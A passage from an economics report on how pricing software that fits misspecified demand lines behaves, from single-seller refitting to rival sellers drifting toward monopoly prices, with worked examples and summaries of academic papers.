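The seller's next prices depend on which sales the software uses to fit the line. Suppose the seller at 7.65 also tries a slightly higher price, fits a new line to those two prices only, moves to the best price on that line and repeats. Its price rises from 7.65 to 8.82, 9.41 and 9.71, and continues toward 10. If it starts at 14.07, its price falls to 12.03, then 11.02, and also approaches 10. Each round halves the distance to 10, the true best price, even though the seller still fits a straight line.

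A little algebra shows why. Write D(p) for true demand and D′(p) for its rate of change, which is negative. A small test around the price p gives a line that touches the curve there, so its slope is b = −D′(p) and its intercept is a = D(p) + bp. With a unit cost of c, the next price is

(a/b + c)/2 = (p + D(p)/b + c)/2

The price stops moving when this equals p, which requires p − c = D(p)/b. Putting −D′(p) in place of b gives

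D(p) + (p − c) × D′(p) = 0

The left side is the rate of change of true profit, (p − c) × D(p). The price can therefore settle only where true profit is flat, which in this market is at its peak. The fitted line has to match the height and slope of true demand at the price the seller is charging, but it can be wrong at every other price.

Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, built a pricing policy on this property and proved that it works with noisy sales. In each stage, the seller charges its current best guess for a number of periods and a slightly different price for the same number of periods, then fits a line to that stage's sales alone to get the next guess. The stages get longer and the gap between the two prices gets smaller, but slowly enough for the sales difference to stand out from the noise. In the version with the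 best guarantee, the gap is one over the fourth root of the number of periods at each price, so it is 0.5 for 16 periods and 0.1 for 10,000.

The proof requires a single seller, a demand curve that does not change over time, one best price inside the permitted range, and noise without too many extreme values. It also limits how sharply demand may bend. At every permitted price,

½ × D(p) × |D″(p)| / D′(p)² < 1

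where D″ measures the bend. The expression on the left is roughly the share of the pricing error that survives each round of refitting. It is zero for a straight line, which the seller gets right in one step, and one half for the exponential curve. For logit demand, an S-shaped curve common in models of consumer choice, the condition holds if fewer than three quarters of potential customers buy at every permitted price.

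Under these conditions, the policy's regret over T periods grows no faster than (log T)² × √T. Keskin and Zeevi's lower limit of √T applies even to a seller who knows that demand is a straight line, so in the long run a seller loses almost nothing by not knowing the shape of demand. The guarantee is weak when T is small, though. If the best revenue is 1 per period and the constant factor in the bound is also 1, the bound exceeds the most the seller could have earned until T reaches about 5,500. Besbes and Zeevi suspect that the logarithmic factor comes from their method of proof.

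Their simulations are more reassuring. They drew 500 demand curves of each type and ran a closely related policy for 1,000 periods. With the lower of two noise levels and the widest price tests, the seller earned 97% of the best possible revenue when demand was exponential, 96% when it was logit and 91% when it was actually a straight line. In the worst setting they tried, logit demand with the higher noise level and narrow price tests, the seller earned 80%.

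### Where refitting goes wrong

The plain estimate-then-optimize loop keeps every sale in one growing record, which undoes much of the benefit. If the seller that tested 5 and 25 adds each new day's sales to the record and fits a line to all of it, the price falls from 14.07 but settles at about 12.4, because the two original tests continue to skew the line. Consumer surplus at that price is 289, a fifth less than at the best price. Besbes and Zeevi found the same dependence on history when they simulated exponential demand with a best price of 2. With a starting price of 4.5, the version that pooled all past data most often had a price of 2.75 after 10,000 periods, while prices in the version that used only recent sales clustered around 2. Many revenue management systems give old data less weight, a practice Besbes and Zeevi consider worth studying for this reason.

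The seller also needs to estimate both the intercept and the slope of the line. Suppose it knows, correctly, that 100 people a day would take the product for free, so it fixes the intercept at 100 and estimates only the slope. Its price then settles at 6.93, where it sells 50 units, half the intercept. More data does not change this price, which is worse than the one the seller would have reached by estimating the intercept too. With other demand curves, this seller's price never settles. Besbes and Zeevi show that it swings back and forth if, at the price where sales are half the intercept, a 1% price rise would lose more than 2% of sales. The seller might well conclude that demand keeps changing, even though only its own price is changing.

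A seller that always returns to the same two test prices fails too. If our seller learns only from sales at prices of 2 and 8, it will charge 7.65 forever.

### Pricing a new product as if demand were a line

Firms that launch a product often have no sales data and keep the first price for a year or more. Cohen, Perakis and Pindyck (2021), in *A Simple Rule for Pricing with Limited Knowledge of Demand*, propose that such a firm price as though demand were a straight line. It then needs only its unit cost and the maximum price, at which sales reach zero:

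price = (maximum price + unit cost)/2

The firm can estimate the maximum price from focus groups, auctions or comparable products. Apple, for example, might have put the maximum for a song download at $2 or $3, based on the price of a compact disc. The rule assumes that the unit cost is known and constant and that the firm does not need to plan how many units it will sell.

Whether the rule overprices depends on the shape of the inverse demand curve, which gives the price at which the firm can sell each quantity. Cohen and colleagues prove that the rule's price is at or above the best price if this curve is convex (steep at first and flatter later), and at or below it if the curve is concave. At the best quantity, the margin of price over cost equals the quantity times the steepness of the curve there. A convex curve is at least as steep at every smaller quantity, so the gap between the maximum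 price and the best price is at least as large as the margin. The best price is therefore at or below the midpoint between cost and the maximum price, which is the price the rule sets. If the curve is concave, the gap is no larger than the margin, so the best price is at or above the midpoint.

For quadratic curves, the best possible profit exceeds the rule's profit by at most 1.2% if the curve is convex and at most 8.9% if it is concave. The effect on buyers is much larger. The table compares the rule's results with those of the best price when unit cost is zero.

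| Inverse demand curve | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (convex) | 36% higher | 6% lower | 42% lower |
| Quadratic, most convex case | 12.5% higher | 1% lower | 20% lower |
| Quadratic, most concave case | 25% lower | 8% lower | 84% higher |
| Cubic (concave) | 33% lower | 16% lower | 152% higher |

For the exponential curve, Cohen and colleagues report a 72% loss of consumer surplus, measured as a share of the smaller surplus that remains under the rule. The seller and its buyers together end up with 21% less than at the best price. With the most concave quadratic curve, they end up with 15% more, since buyers gain more than the seller loses. In general, a convex curve makes both sides worse off, while a concave one transfers money to buyers and increases sales.

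A real firm does not know which case it is in, so Cohen and colleagues also generated 100,000 random falling demand curves. With zero cost, consumer surplus at the best price averaged 1.19 times its level under the rule, so the rule tended to hurt buyers. With a unit cost of half the maximum price, the average ratio was 0.91, so the rule tended to help buyers. Results for individual curves varied widely in both directions. The rule does worst for the seller when a large group of buyers will pay up to the same moderate price and the rule's price is just above it.

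The firm has to judge what the maximum price is. Cohen and colleagues define it in practice as a price at which the firm still serves a few percent of its market. The seller with demand of 100 × exp(−p/10) would sell to 5 customers in 100 at a price of 30, so under the rule it would charge half of that, 15. Its profit would be 9% lower than at the profit-maximizing price, and its buyers' surplus would be 39% lower.

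### Curves that are wrong in other ways

A straight demand line reaches zero sales at some price, which limits how high the chosen price can go. Other common models have no such limit. *Why Analyst Overconfidence About the Functional Form of Demand Models Can Lead to Overpricing* (Montgomery and Bradlow, 1999) examines the double-log model, in which a 1% price rise always reduces sales by the same percentage, called the price elasticity. If the estimated elasticity is below 1, raising the price always increases revenue, and the most profitable price is infinite.

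In the exponential example, a double-log curve through the sales at prices of 2 and 8 has an elasticity of 0.43, so the seller would keep raising its price without limit. A straight line through the same two points gives a best price of 7.65. Both models fit the two tests perfectly and differ only at prices the seller has never charged. Montgomery and Bradlow propose a model that treats demand as fairly certain within the range of past prices and increasingly uncertain beyond it. Its best prices are lower than those of the ordinary double-log model, and they are finite even when the estimated elasticity is below 1, as it tends to be in sales data for whole grocery categories. They suggest that shops may charge less than the profit-maximizing prices implied by fitted models partly because those models understate the uncertainty about demand.

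A wrong model can also give the wrong elasticity inside the tested range. Huang, Rojas and Bass (2008), in *What Happens When Demand Is Estimated with a Misspecified Model?*, simulated markets with two sellers and fitted several models to each. When demand was logit with a true elasticity of 2.99, the linear model gave 2.49. A seller using the textbook rule, which sets the margin at one divided by the elasticity, would then take 40% of the price as margin instead of 33%. The linear model understated elasticity in all three logit markets, but two other models overstated it in two of the three. When true demand was linear, the double-log model's estimate was close, at 3.14 instead of 2.99. These estimates are averages over 100 simulated data sets, and single estimates varied a good deal.

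The linear results fit the pattern in which convex demand goes with high prices. The theorems and simulations cannot show whether overpricing is common in practice, because that depends on the shape of actual demand and on how far the software extrapolates.

### Prices that follow demand

Software can get the slope wrong even when demand is a straight line. The shop described earlier has a demand of 100 − 5p and a unit cost of 4, so its best price is 12. Suppose that demand rises to 110 − 5p in holiday weeks, and that the manager, who knows this, charges the new best price of 13. The shop sells 40 units a day at 12 and 45 a day at 13. If the software has no information about holidays, its fitted line will show sales rising with price.

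Price endogeneity occurs when the price is correlated with something that affects demand but is missing from the model. Sellers tend to raise prices when demand is strong, so buyers usually look less sensitive to price than they are, and the software charges too much.

The shop can correct the error by randomizing part of the price and learning only from that part. Each day, it tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 0.50. If the shop has equally many ordinary and holiday weeks, average sales across them are 40 on the days when it added and 45 on the days when it subtracted. The two groups of days differ by 1 in price and 5 in sales, so the estimated slope is 5, which is the true value.

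Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, developed a method for sellers that adjust prices to product features and seasons. It randomizes part of each price and uses only that part to estimate the slope of demand. In their main simulation, demand was linear in price but curved in one feature, while the fitted model was linear in both. The true price slope was 0.90. After 5,000 periods, the usual greedy program estimated it at 0.50, the lowest value allowed. So did a program that randomized its prices but fitted the line to the whole price. The new method estimated it at 0.91. For a product with an average feature value, the biased estimates lead to a price of 1.50, compared with 1.14 for the best linear model.

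The gap was larger in three years of sales data from an anonymous American department store chain. For one group of products, ordinary least squares gave a slope of 0.022. A correction that used price movements in the chain's other districts raised it to 0.278, more than 12 times as large. For another group, the uncorrected data implied that sales rose with price. The researchers think managers had based prices on factors the data did not record, such as an item's production cost.

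Nambiar and colleagues then simulated 35 weeks of pricing on a demand model built from these data, keeping each price within 20% of what the store had really charged. Their method earned 7% to 20% more revenue than the greedy program. They do not report what customers would have paid, but because the greedy program badly understated price sensitivity, the correction should lower prices overall and benefit both seller and buyers.

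### Price tests in which products compete

Randomizing prices does not help if the groups in the test affect each other. Online platforms usually raise the price of some products and leave others unchanged, to avoid showing customers different prices for the same item. Shoppers can then switch from the more expensive products to the cheaper ones, and the test counts these switches as lost sales. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) shows that this interference can reverse the sign of the measured effect on profit.

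Suppose one firm owns both products from the earlier two-shop example, where the first sells 50 − 7.5p₁ + 5p₂ units a day and the unit cost is 4. It charges 10 for each product and sells 25 units of each, for a profit of 150 per product. If the firm raised both prices to 11, it would sell 22.5 units of each, and its profit would rise to 157.50 per product.

The firm instead raises only the first product's price. That product now sells 17.5 units and earns 122.50, while the second sells 30 and earns 180. The higher price earns 57.50 less in this test, so the firm concludes that it should cut prices.

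With small test steps, the firm would keep cutting its prices until its tests showed no difference, which in this market happens at 6.67. That is below even the competitive price of 8, because the test counts each switching customer twice, as a loss for the more expensive product and a gain for the cheaper one. The mistake raises consumer surplus to 444 a day, from 160 at the monopoly price of 12.

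The reversal happens only when the price is below the monopoly price. Above it, the test correctly favours a cut but exaggerates the benefit. Johari and colleagues prove that, in a model of a booking platform, there is always a range of prices just below the monopoly price where the test wrongly favours a cut. In their simulations, a platform that followed such tests earned over 4% less than its maximum profit when supply and demand were roughly balanced, and as much as 20% to 40% less when they were very unbalanced.

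Johari and colleagues also checked whether the problem is plausible on Airbnb, the home-rental site, using other researchers' estimates for four classes of listing in ten American cities. For economy listings in Boston, the estimated cost is $81.40 a night and the elasticity is 2.33, which implies a monopoly price of about $143. If a 1% rise in the price of the tested listings increased bookings of the others by 2%, and the elasticity stayed constant, a test would mislead the platform at any price from about $97 up to $143. If bookings of the others rose by only 1%, the range would start at about $106. Misleading tests could therefore be common, but Johari and colleagues had neither the actual prices nor the size of the switching effect.

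There is a simple correction for tests that split products equally. In the example, the two products' sales differ by 12.5 units during the test. The product whose price stayed at 10 sold 25 units before the test and 30 during it, a rise of 5. Subtracting twice that rise from 12.5 leaves 2.5, which is what each product would lose if both prices went up. The correction assumes that demand stays the same before and during the test.

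Buyers can also move their purchases from one day to another. Nambiar and colleagues show that the prices of many items in the department store data fell together as the season went on, so a regular customer had good reason to wait. Suppose the shop with demand of 100 − 5p charges 12 one day and 10 the next, and 5 customers who would have bought at 12 wait for the lower price. The shop sells 35 units and then 55, instead of 40 and 50. The fitted slope is 10, twice the true one, and the software sets the price at 9.75. Once the shop charges 9.75 every day, customers have no discount to wait for, and it sells about 51 units a day instead of the predicted 57.5.

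## Theory: what happens when the demand model leaves out competitors

In the price tests just described, one firm owned both products, and shoppers who switched between them made demand look more sensitive to price than it was. When the products belong to rival firms, demand can instead look less sensitive than it is. If a seller has usually raised its price in the same weeks as its rival, its customers had little reason to switch, so its sales fell little when its price rose. Software that fits a demand line to this record, with no term for the rival's price, will charge too much. If the rival's software makes the same mistake, both sellers' prices can end up far above the competitive level.

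Leaving competitors out of a demand model can cause omitted-variable bias. Economists agree on how this bias works but disagree about how often rivals' prices move together and whether sellers who keep testing prices would correct the error without meaning to.

### How a missing rival flattens the demand line

Suppose two sellers offer similar products, and each sells this many units a day:

q = a − b × (own price) + c × (rival's price)

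Now c is the number of sales a seller gains when its rival raises its price by one unit. The unit cost is zero. With a = b = 1 and c = ½ (sales in thousands), the competitive price is a/(2b − c) = 0.667 and the monopoly price is a/(2(b − c)) = 1.

Both sellers run the estimate-then-optimize loop, and both fit sales to their own price alone. Their records start with three days of varied prices.

| Day | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's sales | Second seller's sales |
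|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Least squares gives both sellers the same demand line, 1.2 − 0.75p, and the best price on that line is 1.2/(2 × 0.75) = 0.80. On day 4 both charge 0.80 and sell 0.60, exactly as the line predicts, so refitting changes nothing. Both sellers keep charging 20% more than the competitive price, and neither sees any sign of a mistake in its sales data.

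The fitted slope is 0.75, although the true slope is 1. The difference comes from how the two prices moved. Multiply the two sellers' price deviations from their averages day by day, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the seller's own squared deviations. The result is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. This number, r, is the regression coefficient of the rival's price on the seller's own price. It means that when the first seller charged 1 more, its rival charged 0.5 more on average, which sent c × 0.5 = 0.25 sales back to the first seller. The fitted slope is therefore

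b − cr

The line still passes through the average point. If both prices average p, each seller's average sales are a − bp + cp, and the fitted intercept is a + cp − crp. The loop comes to rest when the best price on the fitted line equals p:

p = (a + cp − crp) / (2(b − cr))

Solving for p gives the resting price:

p = a / (2b − c − cr)

When both sellers charge p, each sells 1 − p/2, and nobody buys at a price above 2. Consumer surplus per product is therefore the area of a triangle, ½ × (1 − p/2) × (2 − p).

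| r | Fitted slope | Resting price | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.563 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.667 (competitive) | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 (monopoly) | 0.500 | 0.250 |

If the two prices always moved in step, r is 1. Each seller's record then shows how sales respond when both prices change. A single owner of both products would use that response to set prices, so the software charges the monopoly price. In the two-shop market from the start of the report, where the unit cost is 4, this would raise both shops' prices from 8 to 12. If the prices moved in opposite directions, each seller overestimates how sensitive its sales are to its own price, and buyers pay less than the competitive price.

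Leaving the rival out does no harm when r is zero. The intercept then absorbs the effect of the rival's average price, the slope is right, and the seller charges its best price given that average.

### A range of possible resting prices

Researchers in revenue management, the field that studies pricing for airlines and hotels, often leave competitors out of their models. Some conjectured that such models account for competition anyway. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examined this conjecture, building on the economist Kirman's work since 1975 on firms with mistaken beliefs about demand. In its model, two sellers repeatedly fit demand lines to noise-free sales data, each as if it were a monopolist. Prices could converge to the competitive price, the monopoly price or something else, depending on where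 they started.

Cooper and colleagues' proof works much like the three-day record above. For each target price in a certain range, they construct a three-period history that freezes both sellers at that price. Baek and colleagues reproduce the result in their own model and compute the range. With the numbers used here, it runs from 0.50 to 1 for two sellers but only from 0.643 to 1 for ten, because ten prices can all move together but cannot all move in opposite directions to one another. A market with many sellers therefore has little room for resting prices below the competitive price, but as much room above it as a market with two.

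However, a range of possible prices is not a forecast. The construction works only if prices in the past data already moved together by the right amount, and a sceptic could object that separate firms with separate managers are unlikely to produce such data.

### Why independent prices come to move together

Baek and colleagues address the sceptical objection by starting with no connection between the sellers. In the period of random prices before the loop, each firm varies its price around its own average, independently of the others. Baek and colleagues also show that the random prices are not essential, because the dynamics are the same if each firm instead starts from a prior belief about its demand line and updates it.

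Suppose both sellers start by testing prices around 0.90. The tests are independent, so r is about zero and both sellers estimate the slope correctly. Each seller's best price against a rival charging 0.90 is (1 + 0.45)/2 = 0.725, so both cut their prices at the same time. Each seller's data now include a period when both prices were high, followed by a period when both were low, so r becomes positive. This flattens the fitted slopes, and the software charges more than the true best response.

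Most of the proof shows that the common movement doesn't fade later. Once every seller charges less than its own past average, no seller can be the first to rise above its average. When a seller's price has climbed back to its average, its latest price adds nothing to its measured price variation, so its fitted slope doesn't change. But the other sellers' average prices are still falling, which lowers this seller's intercept and pushes its price down. All sellers therefore stay on the same side of their own averages, and each day adds to the evidence that prices move together. If they all start too low, the same argument applies with the directions reversed.

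Under the theorem, prices follow a set of differential equations in the limit where the testing period and the later period are both long. Baek and colleagues also solve these equations by computer for cases the proof does not cover.

### Which starting prices lead above the competitive level

The theorem applies only if every seller's first price adjustment goes in the same direction. In the example, a seller's best response to a rival's price p is 0.5 + 0.25p. If one seller tests prices around 0.90, the other must test above 0.725 for both to lower their prices. If the second seller tests around 0.70 instead, it raises its price while the first cuts, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

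Baek and colleagues call the two regions that satisfy the condition best-response cones, one above the competitive price and one below it. If sellers start in the upper cone, their prices stay above the competitive level throughout, and if they start in the lower cone, their prices rise above it after a waiting period. With two sellers, the cones cover more than a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages, whatever the demand parameters. Two sellers who start outside the cones still end up inside one or on its edge, so they would meet the condition if they later ran new tests around the prices inside it.

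Having more sellers does not make the condition harder to meet, provided that they start with similar prices. In Baek and colleagues' analysis, two firms draw their averages from a wide band, and the others draw theirs from the range between those two. When c is half as large as b, the chance of landing in a cone is at least 37.5% for two firms and at least 42% for ten. If all firms drew their averages from the whole band, the chance would shrink rapidly as the number of firms grew. The result therefore depends on firms basing their starting prices on current market prices, which seems plausible for petrol or flats but less so for new kinds of product.

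The symmetric case shows how far prices can rise. In this case, all sellers test prices around the same value s, with very small random variation, and the loop runs for a long time.

- If s lies between the competitive and the monopoly price, the price stays at s. Two sellers who test around 0.80 start to cut their prices, but their small common movement quickly brings r to 0.5, and 0.80 is then a resting price.
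- If s is below the competitive price, the price goes all the way to the monopoly level. Two sellers who test around 0.50 both want to charge more. Practically all the price variation in their records is this joint rise, so r approaches 1.
- If s is above the monopoly price, the price falls to the monopoly level and stops there.

The second result seems perverse because sellers who begin by undercharging end up overcharging the most. It also implies that small differences can lead to very different prices. Baek and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations in which both sellers tested prices around 0.66, just below the competitive price of 0.667. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the competitive price, and the rest ended close to the monopoly price.

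Larger random variation during the tests moves all these outcomes toward the competitive price, because it adds independent price changes to each seller's record and dilutes the shared ones. With fairly noisy tests, ten sellers and starting bands spread between 0.40 and 1, the final price averaged 0.758 and ranged from 0.652 to 1.000. Prices ended above the competitive level for 79% of the bands, and those that ended below it were only slightly below.

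### A simulation based on Boston rents

Baek and colleagues simulated the rental market of central Boston to test whether the mechanism still operates when firms differ and demand is not linear. They took demand estimates from Calder-Wang and Kim's (2024) study of American apartment buildings, and the rentals and households from census survey data. The simulation has 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households with incomes of at least $30,000. Each household chooses one rental or none, and its sensitivity to rent depends on its income.

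Each rental counts as a separate firm, which fits a logit demand curve to its own past rents and share of tenants and leaves out the other 800 rentals. A rental's cost includes what the landlord gives up by letting now rather than later, and for the middle half of rentals it is 82% to 88% of the observed rent. The observed rents are the competitive benchmark. If one owner set all rents to maximize joint profit, most would be 24% to 26% above that benchmark, so a $2,500 rent would become about $3,125.

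In the main experiment, landlords tested rents for 50 periods and then ran the loop for 450. The average test rent ranged from 20% below the competitive level to 30% above it. The median rent ended above the competitive level for most of that range, and the tenth-percentile rent did too, except when the tests centred on the competitive level. Rents rose most when all landlords had started too low or too high. They climbed toward the monopoly benchmark when starting rents were close together, and still rose, but by less, when starting rents were more scattered.

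The effect was visible after five periods of the loop and mostly complete after 50. Fifty periods is about a year if landlords reprice weekly, or four years if they reprice monthly.

The simulation is good evidence that curved demand and differences between products do not remove the bias. It is weaker evidence about actual rents, because its landlords experiment only at the start, do not track their neighbours' rents and own one flat each, and demand never changes. The most contested of these simplifications is that landlords stop experimenting.

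### Sellers who never stop testing

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study the same kind of seller, which they call oblivious because it leaves rivals' prices out of its demand model. Their sellers keep testing prices by adding a random amount to the price that looks best, and the outcome depends on how the size of that amount changes over time.

If the tests shrink, average prices settle, but the level they reach depends on chance. In one of Wu and Zeevi's simulated markets, the competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. Separate runs with the same two sellers ended near either price or in between. When both sellers followed the same schedule, most runs ended above the competitive price. Baek and colleagues found broadly the same, and Wu and Zeevi describe the two sets of results as complementary.

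When one seller tested much more than the other, however, the final prices clustered tightly around the competitive level. Each seller's r is the common price movement divided by that seller's own price variation, so the two values of r multiply to the squared correlation between the prices, which cannot exceed 1. If the first seller's squared deviations add up to 100 times the second's, its r is one hundredth of the second's and therefore at most 0.1. The first seller then estimates its slope almost correctly and charges close to its best response, though the second seller's estimate may still be badly wrong. Wu and Zeevi conclude that near-monopoly outcomes require sellers to test in the same way, which they consider unlikely unless the sellers coordinate.

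They then argue that the misled seller and its rival have the same reason to test more, and that both end up testing permanently at a constant rate. With constant testing, prices converge to the competitive level. Their proof requires the tests to be strong relative to the feedback between sellers, but prices also converged in 18 simulated settings that fell far short of this requirement.

The three-day example shows why constant testing works. The squared deviations of each seller's own price start at a total of 0.02, of which 0.01 is common movement. If each seller then tosses a coin every day to decide whether to raise or lower its price by 0.05, each toss adds 0.0025 to that total, which exceeds 2.5 after 1,000 days. The common part stays small because the tosses are independent and the sellers' prices otherwise move together only while they are adjusting. As a result, r shrinks toward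 zero, the price drifts from 0.80 toward 0.667, and consumer surplus per product rises from 0.360 toward 0.444.

The coin tosses cost each seller b × 0.05² = 0.0025 a day, about half a percent of its profit. Wu and Zeevi call this cost an exploration tax. But in this example the sellers lose far more from the fall in prices, which cuts each one's profit from 0.480 to 0.444. That weakens the argument that sellers will be drawn into constant testing. A seller stuck at 0.80 that discovers the true slope can raise its profit by cutting its price to 0.70, but only to 0.49, and only until the other seller's price comes down too. Wu and Zeevi measure the misled seller's regret against the best it could have earned given its rivals' prices, and acknowledge that a seller can earn good revenue while its regret is large. Two sellers who test little, by habit or for fear of annoying customers, might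 stay at high prices for a long time without either seeing a reason to change.

Yang, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Driven to Collusion*, also let oblivious sellers vary their prices at random in every period. Like Baek and colleagues, they found that independent variation led to the competitive price. Prices were higher only when sellers imitated one another's prices.

### Tests that move together

Prices return to the competitive level when sellers use independent coin tosses to set their price tests. However, *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why sellers' tests may not be independent.

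- Amazon limits how often software can request and change prices, which encourages automated pricing systems to work in batches at common times.
- Many sellers rent the same repricing software, which may push out price changes to all its clients on one schedule. Light and Wang cite a study by Musolff that found repricing tools on Amazon resetting prices at night.
- A change in demand across the market can make many sellers' systems start testing again at once.
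- Platforms run sales such as Black Friday, in which a large number of sellers cut prices together.

In their model, sellers test prices in batches, like the stages of Besbes and Zeevi's policy for a single seller, but after each batch a seller moves its central price only part of the way to the best price on the fitted line. The prices converge if demand is not too curved and buyers respond strongly enough to a seller's own price compared with its rivals' prices. The average squared distance from the final price shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time.

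The final price depends on r, which here comes only from the tests. If each seller alternates between a high and a low test price, r is the probability that the rival charges its high price when the seller does, minus the probability that the rival charges its high price when the seller charges its low one. Suppose two sellers use the same repricing tool, which spends half the time in each of two states. In one state, each seller has a 75% chance of posting its high test price, and in the other, a 25% chance. Then r is 0.25, and the final price in the example is 0.727, or 9% above the competitive price. If the tool always raised and lowered both sellers' test prices together, they would reach the monopoly price, even if neither knew that the other used the tool.

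An older economic model gives the same outcome. In 1924 Bowley proposed analysing firms that each expect rivals to follow a price change to some degree, and economists call these expectations conjectural variations. With r = 0.5, a seller prices as though it expected its rival to match half of any price rise. Light and Wang's sellers have no such expectations and may not know who their rivals are, but the flattened demand line leads them to charge the same prices as sellers with those expectations.

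If every seller includes every rival's price in its demand model, the bias disappears and prices converge to the competitive level, even when all the price tests are correlated. Including only some rivals' prices can push prices below that level. Suppose two small shops both follow a large retailer's price tests up and down, but whenever one shop goes slightly higher than the retailer, the other goes slightly lower. All three prices are positively correlated. Each shop's software controls for the retailer's price but not the other shop's, so the remaining rises in a shop's own price coincide with price cuts at the other shop. The shop therefore loses more sales than its own price rise would cause, overestimates how sensitive its customers are to its price, and charges too little. Light and Wang construct a market of this kind in which the small sellers' bias is negative, and show that prices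 can fall below the competitive level when sellers begin to see some of their rivals' prices, then rise back to it when they see them all.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Lin and Sarıtaç, 2025) reaches related conclusions for two sellers who both ignore each other. According to Baek and colleagues, it gives a condition under which prices converge to the competitive level, and shows that prices can end up higher if the sellers' price tests are correlated or if their software updates prices at different speeds.

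### The assumptions that separate the results

All these models contain the same bias, and they reach different prices because they make different assumptions about the data that sellers collect.

| Model | Price tests | Are the tests related? | Rivals' prices in the demand model | Where prices settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | Only at the start | Independent | None | Above competitive if sellers start on the same side |
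| Wu and Zeevi | Shrinking, same schedule | Independent | None | Anywhere in a range, mostly above competitive |
| Wu and Zeevi | Shrinking, one seller tests far more | Independent | None | Near competitive |
| Wu and Zeevi | Constant | Independent | None | Competitive |
| Light and Wang | Repeated in batches, shrinking | Independent | None | Competitive |
| Light and Wang | Repeated in batches, shrinking | Positively correlated | None | Above competitive |
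| Light and Wang | Repeated in batches, shrinking | Positively correlated | Some | Above or below competitive |
| Light and Wang | Repeated in batches, shrinking | Any | All | Competitive |

Independent tests shrink in both the second and fifth rows, but the results differ because the software treats old data differently. Wu and Zeevi's sellers, like Baek and colleagues', fit their lines to the whole record, so any period in which all prices rose or fell together stays in the data. Light and Wang's sellers use only the latest batch, during which their central prices don't move. Discarding old sales, which helped a single seller with curved demand in the previous section, also removes most of the common movement in rivals' prices.

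Some evidence bears on which assumptions are realistic. The Boston Consulting Group found that pricing executives rarely run active tests, which favours the models in which testing stops or fades, though the finding dates from 2003 and online sellers can now test far more easily. Shared repricing software and shared costs both make correlated prices more likely. Two petrol stations supplied by the same refinery will tend to raise prices in the same week, and if their software does not control for the wholesale price, r rises even without tests.

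Figures on whether sellers take account of rivals' prices conflict. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a working paper by Hansen, Misra and Pai, cites a 2016 estimate that only 2.4% of the sellers studied on Amazon used algorithms that consider competitors' prices. In the European Commission's inquiry, 53% of online retailers tracked competitors' prices. But a retailer can track rivals' prices and match them by a simple rule without including them in a demand model.

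No one has fitted any of these models to the price records of real competing sellers who use estimate-then-optimize software. The size of r in such records would be the most direct evidence on the dispute, and a researcher could compute it from prices alone.

### Whether sellers gain from the mistake

If sellers earned more by including rivals' prices in their demand models, they might start doing so on their own. Theory suggests that prices approach competitive levels when all sellers include them. *Online Price Competition under Generalized Linear Demands* (2025) analyses sellers who learn demand as a function of everyone's prices, observing either the quantity sold or only whether a customer bought. The average squared distance from competitive prices falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of periods, so four times as many periods roughly halves it. It also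 grows with the square of the number of sellers, since each has more rivals to account for.

Wu and Zeevi compare the revenue of two sellers in a market where each would earn 3.19 per period at the competitive price and 3.91 at the monopoly price.

| First seller | Second seller | First seller's revenue | Second seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rival, large constant tests | Ignores rival, large constant tests | 2.99 | 2.99 |
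| Ignores rival, smaller constant tests | Ignores rival, smaller constant tests | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Ignores rival, constant tests | Includes rival, shrinking tests | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| Includes rival, shrinking tests | Includes rival, shrinking tests | 3.19 | 3.19 |

A seller that includes its rival's price can test less, because it no longer needs random variation to cancel the bias. If it could also predict its rival's next price exactly, it would earn 3.41. Wu and Zeevi conclude that including rivals is better whatever the other seller does, and that the only stable market is one in which every seller does so. This conclusion depends on their assumption that two sellers who ignore each other will test forever. If such sellers stopped testing and settled halfway to the monopoly price, each would earn about 3.73, more than in any row of the table.

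*Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion about what is profitable. In its example, two firms each sell 20 − (own price) + 0.8 × (rival's price) units a day, plus or minus a random amount, and have no unit costs. Each firm asks an analyst to estimate price sensitivity from a few weeks of discounts. Staff offer the discounts on quiet days, when they have time, so prices are correlated with demand (price endogeneity). A sophisticated analyst corrects for this. A naive analyst doesn't, and with a discount of 5 and daily demand 1 unit above or below normal, estimates price sensitivity at 60% of its true value.

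| Analysts | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both sophisticated | 17 and 17 | 277 and 277 |
| One naive, one sophisticated | 22 and 19 | 287 and 351 |
| Both naive | 25 and 25 | 375 and 375 |

A firm that replaces a sophisticated analyst with a naive one raises its own profit, whichever kind its rival has. The firm charges more than would maximize its immediate profit, but its rival responds by raising its price too, and the firm gains more from that increase than it loses by overcharging. Berman and Heller assume that firms are more likely to dismiss their analysts when profits are low, so over time both firms end up with naive ones. Consumer surplus per product then falls from about 694 to 563 a day.

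Bad estimates raise profits in this model because they last. The rival has time to adjust its price to them, and no later test corrects them. In Wu and Zeevi's market, constant testing removes the bias, so the seller bears the cost of the tests without gaining from biased estimates. Berman and Heller point to studies in which firms' prices were consistent with underestimated price sensitivity, but such prices could equally come from plain error. Their model suggests why the error might persist. If one of the two firms with naive analysts corrected its estimate, its price would fall from 25 to 19 and its profit from 375 to 351.

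## Simulations of competing pricing algorithms

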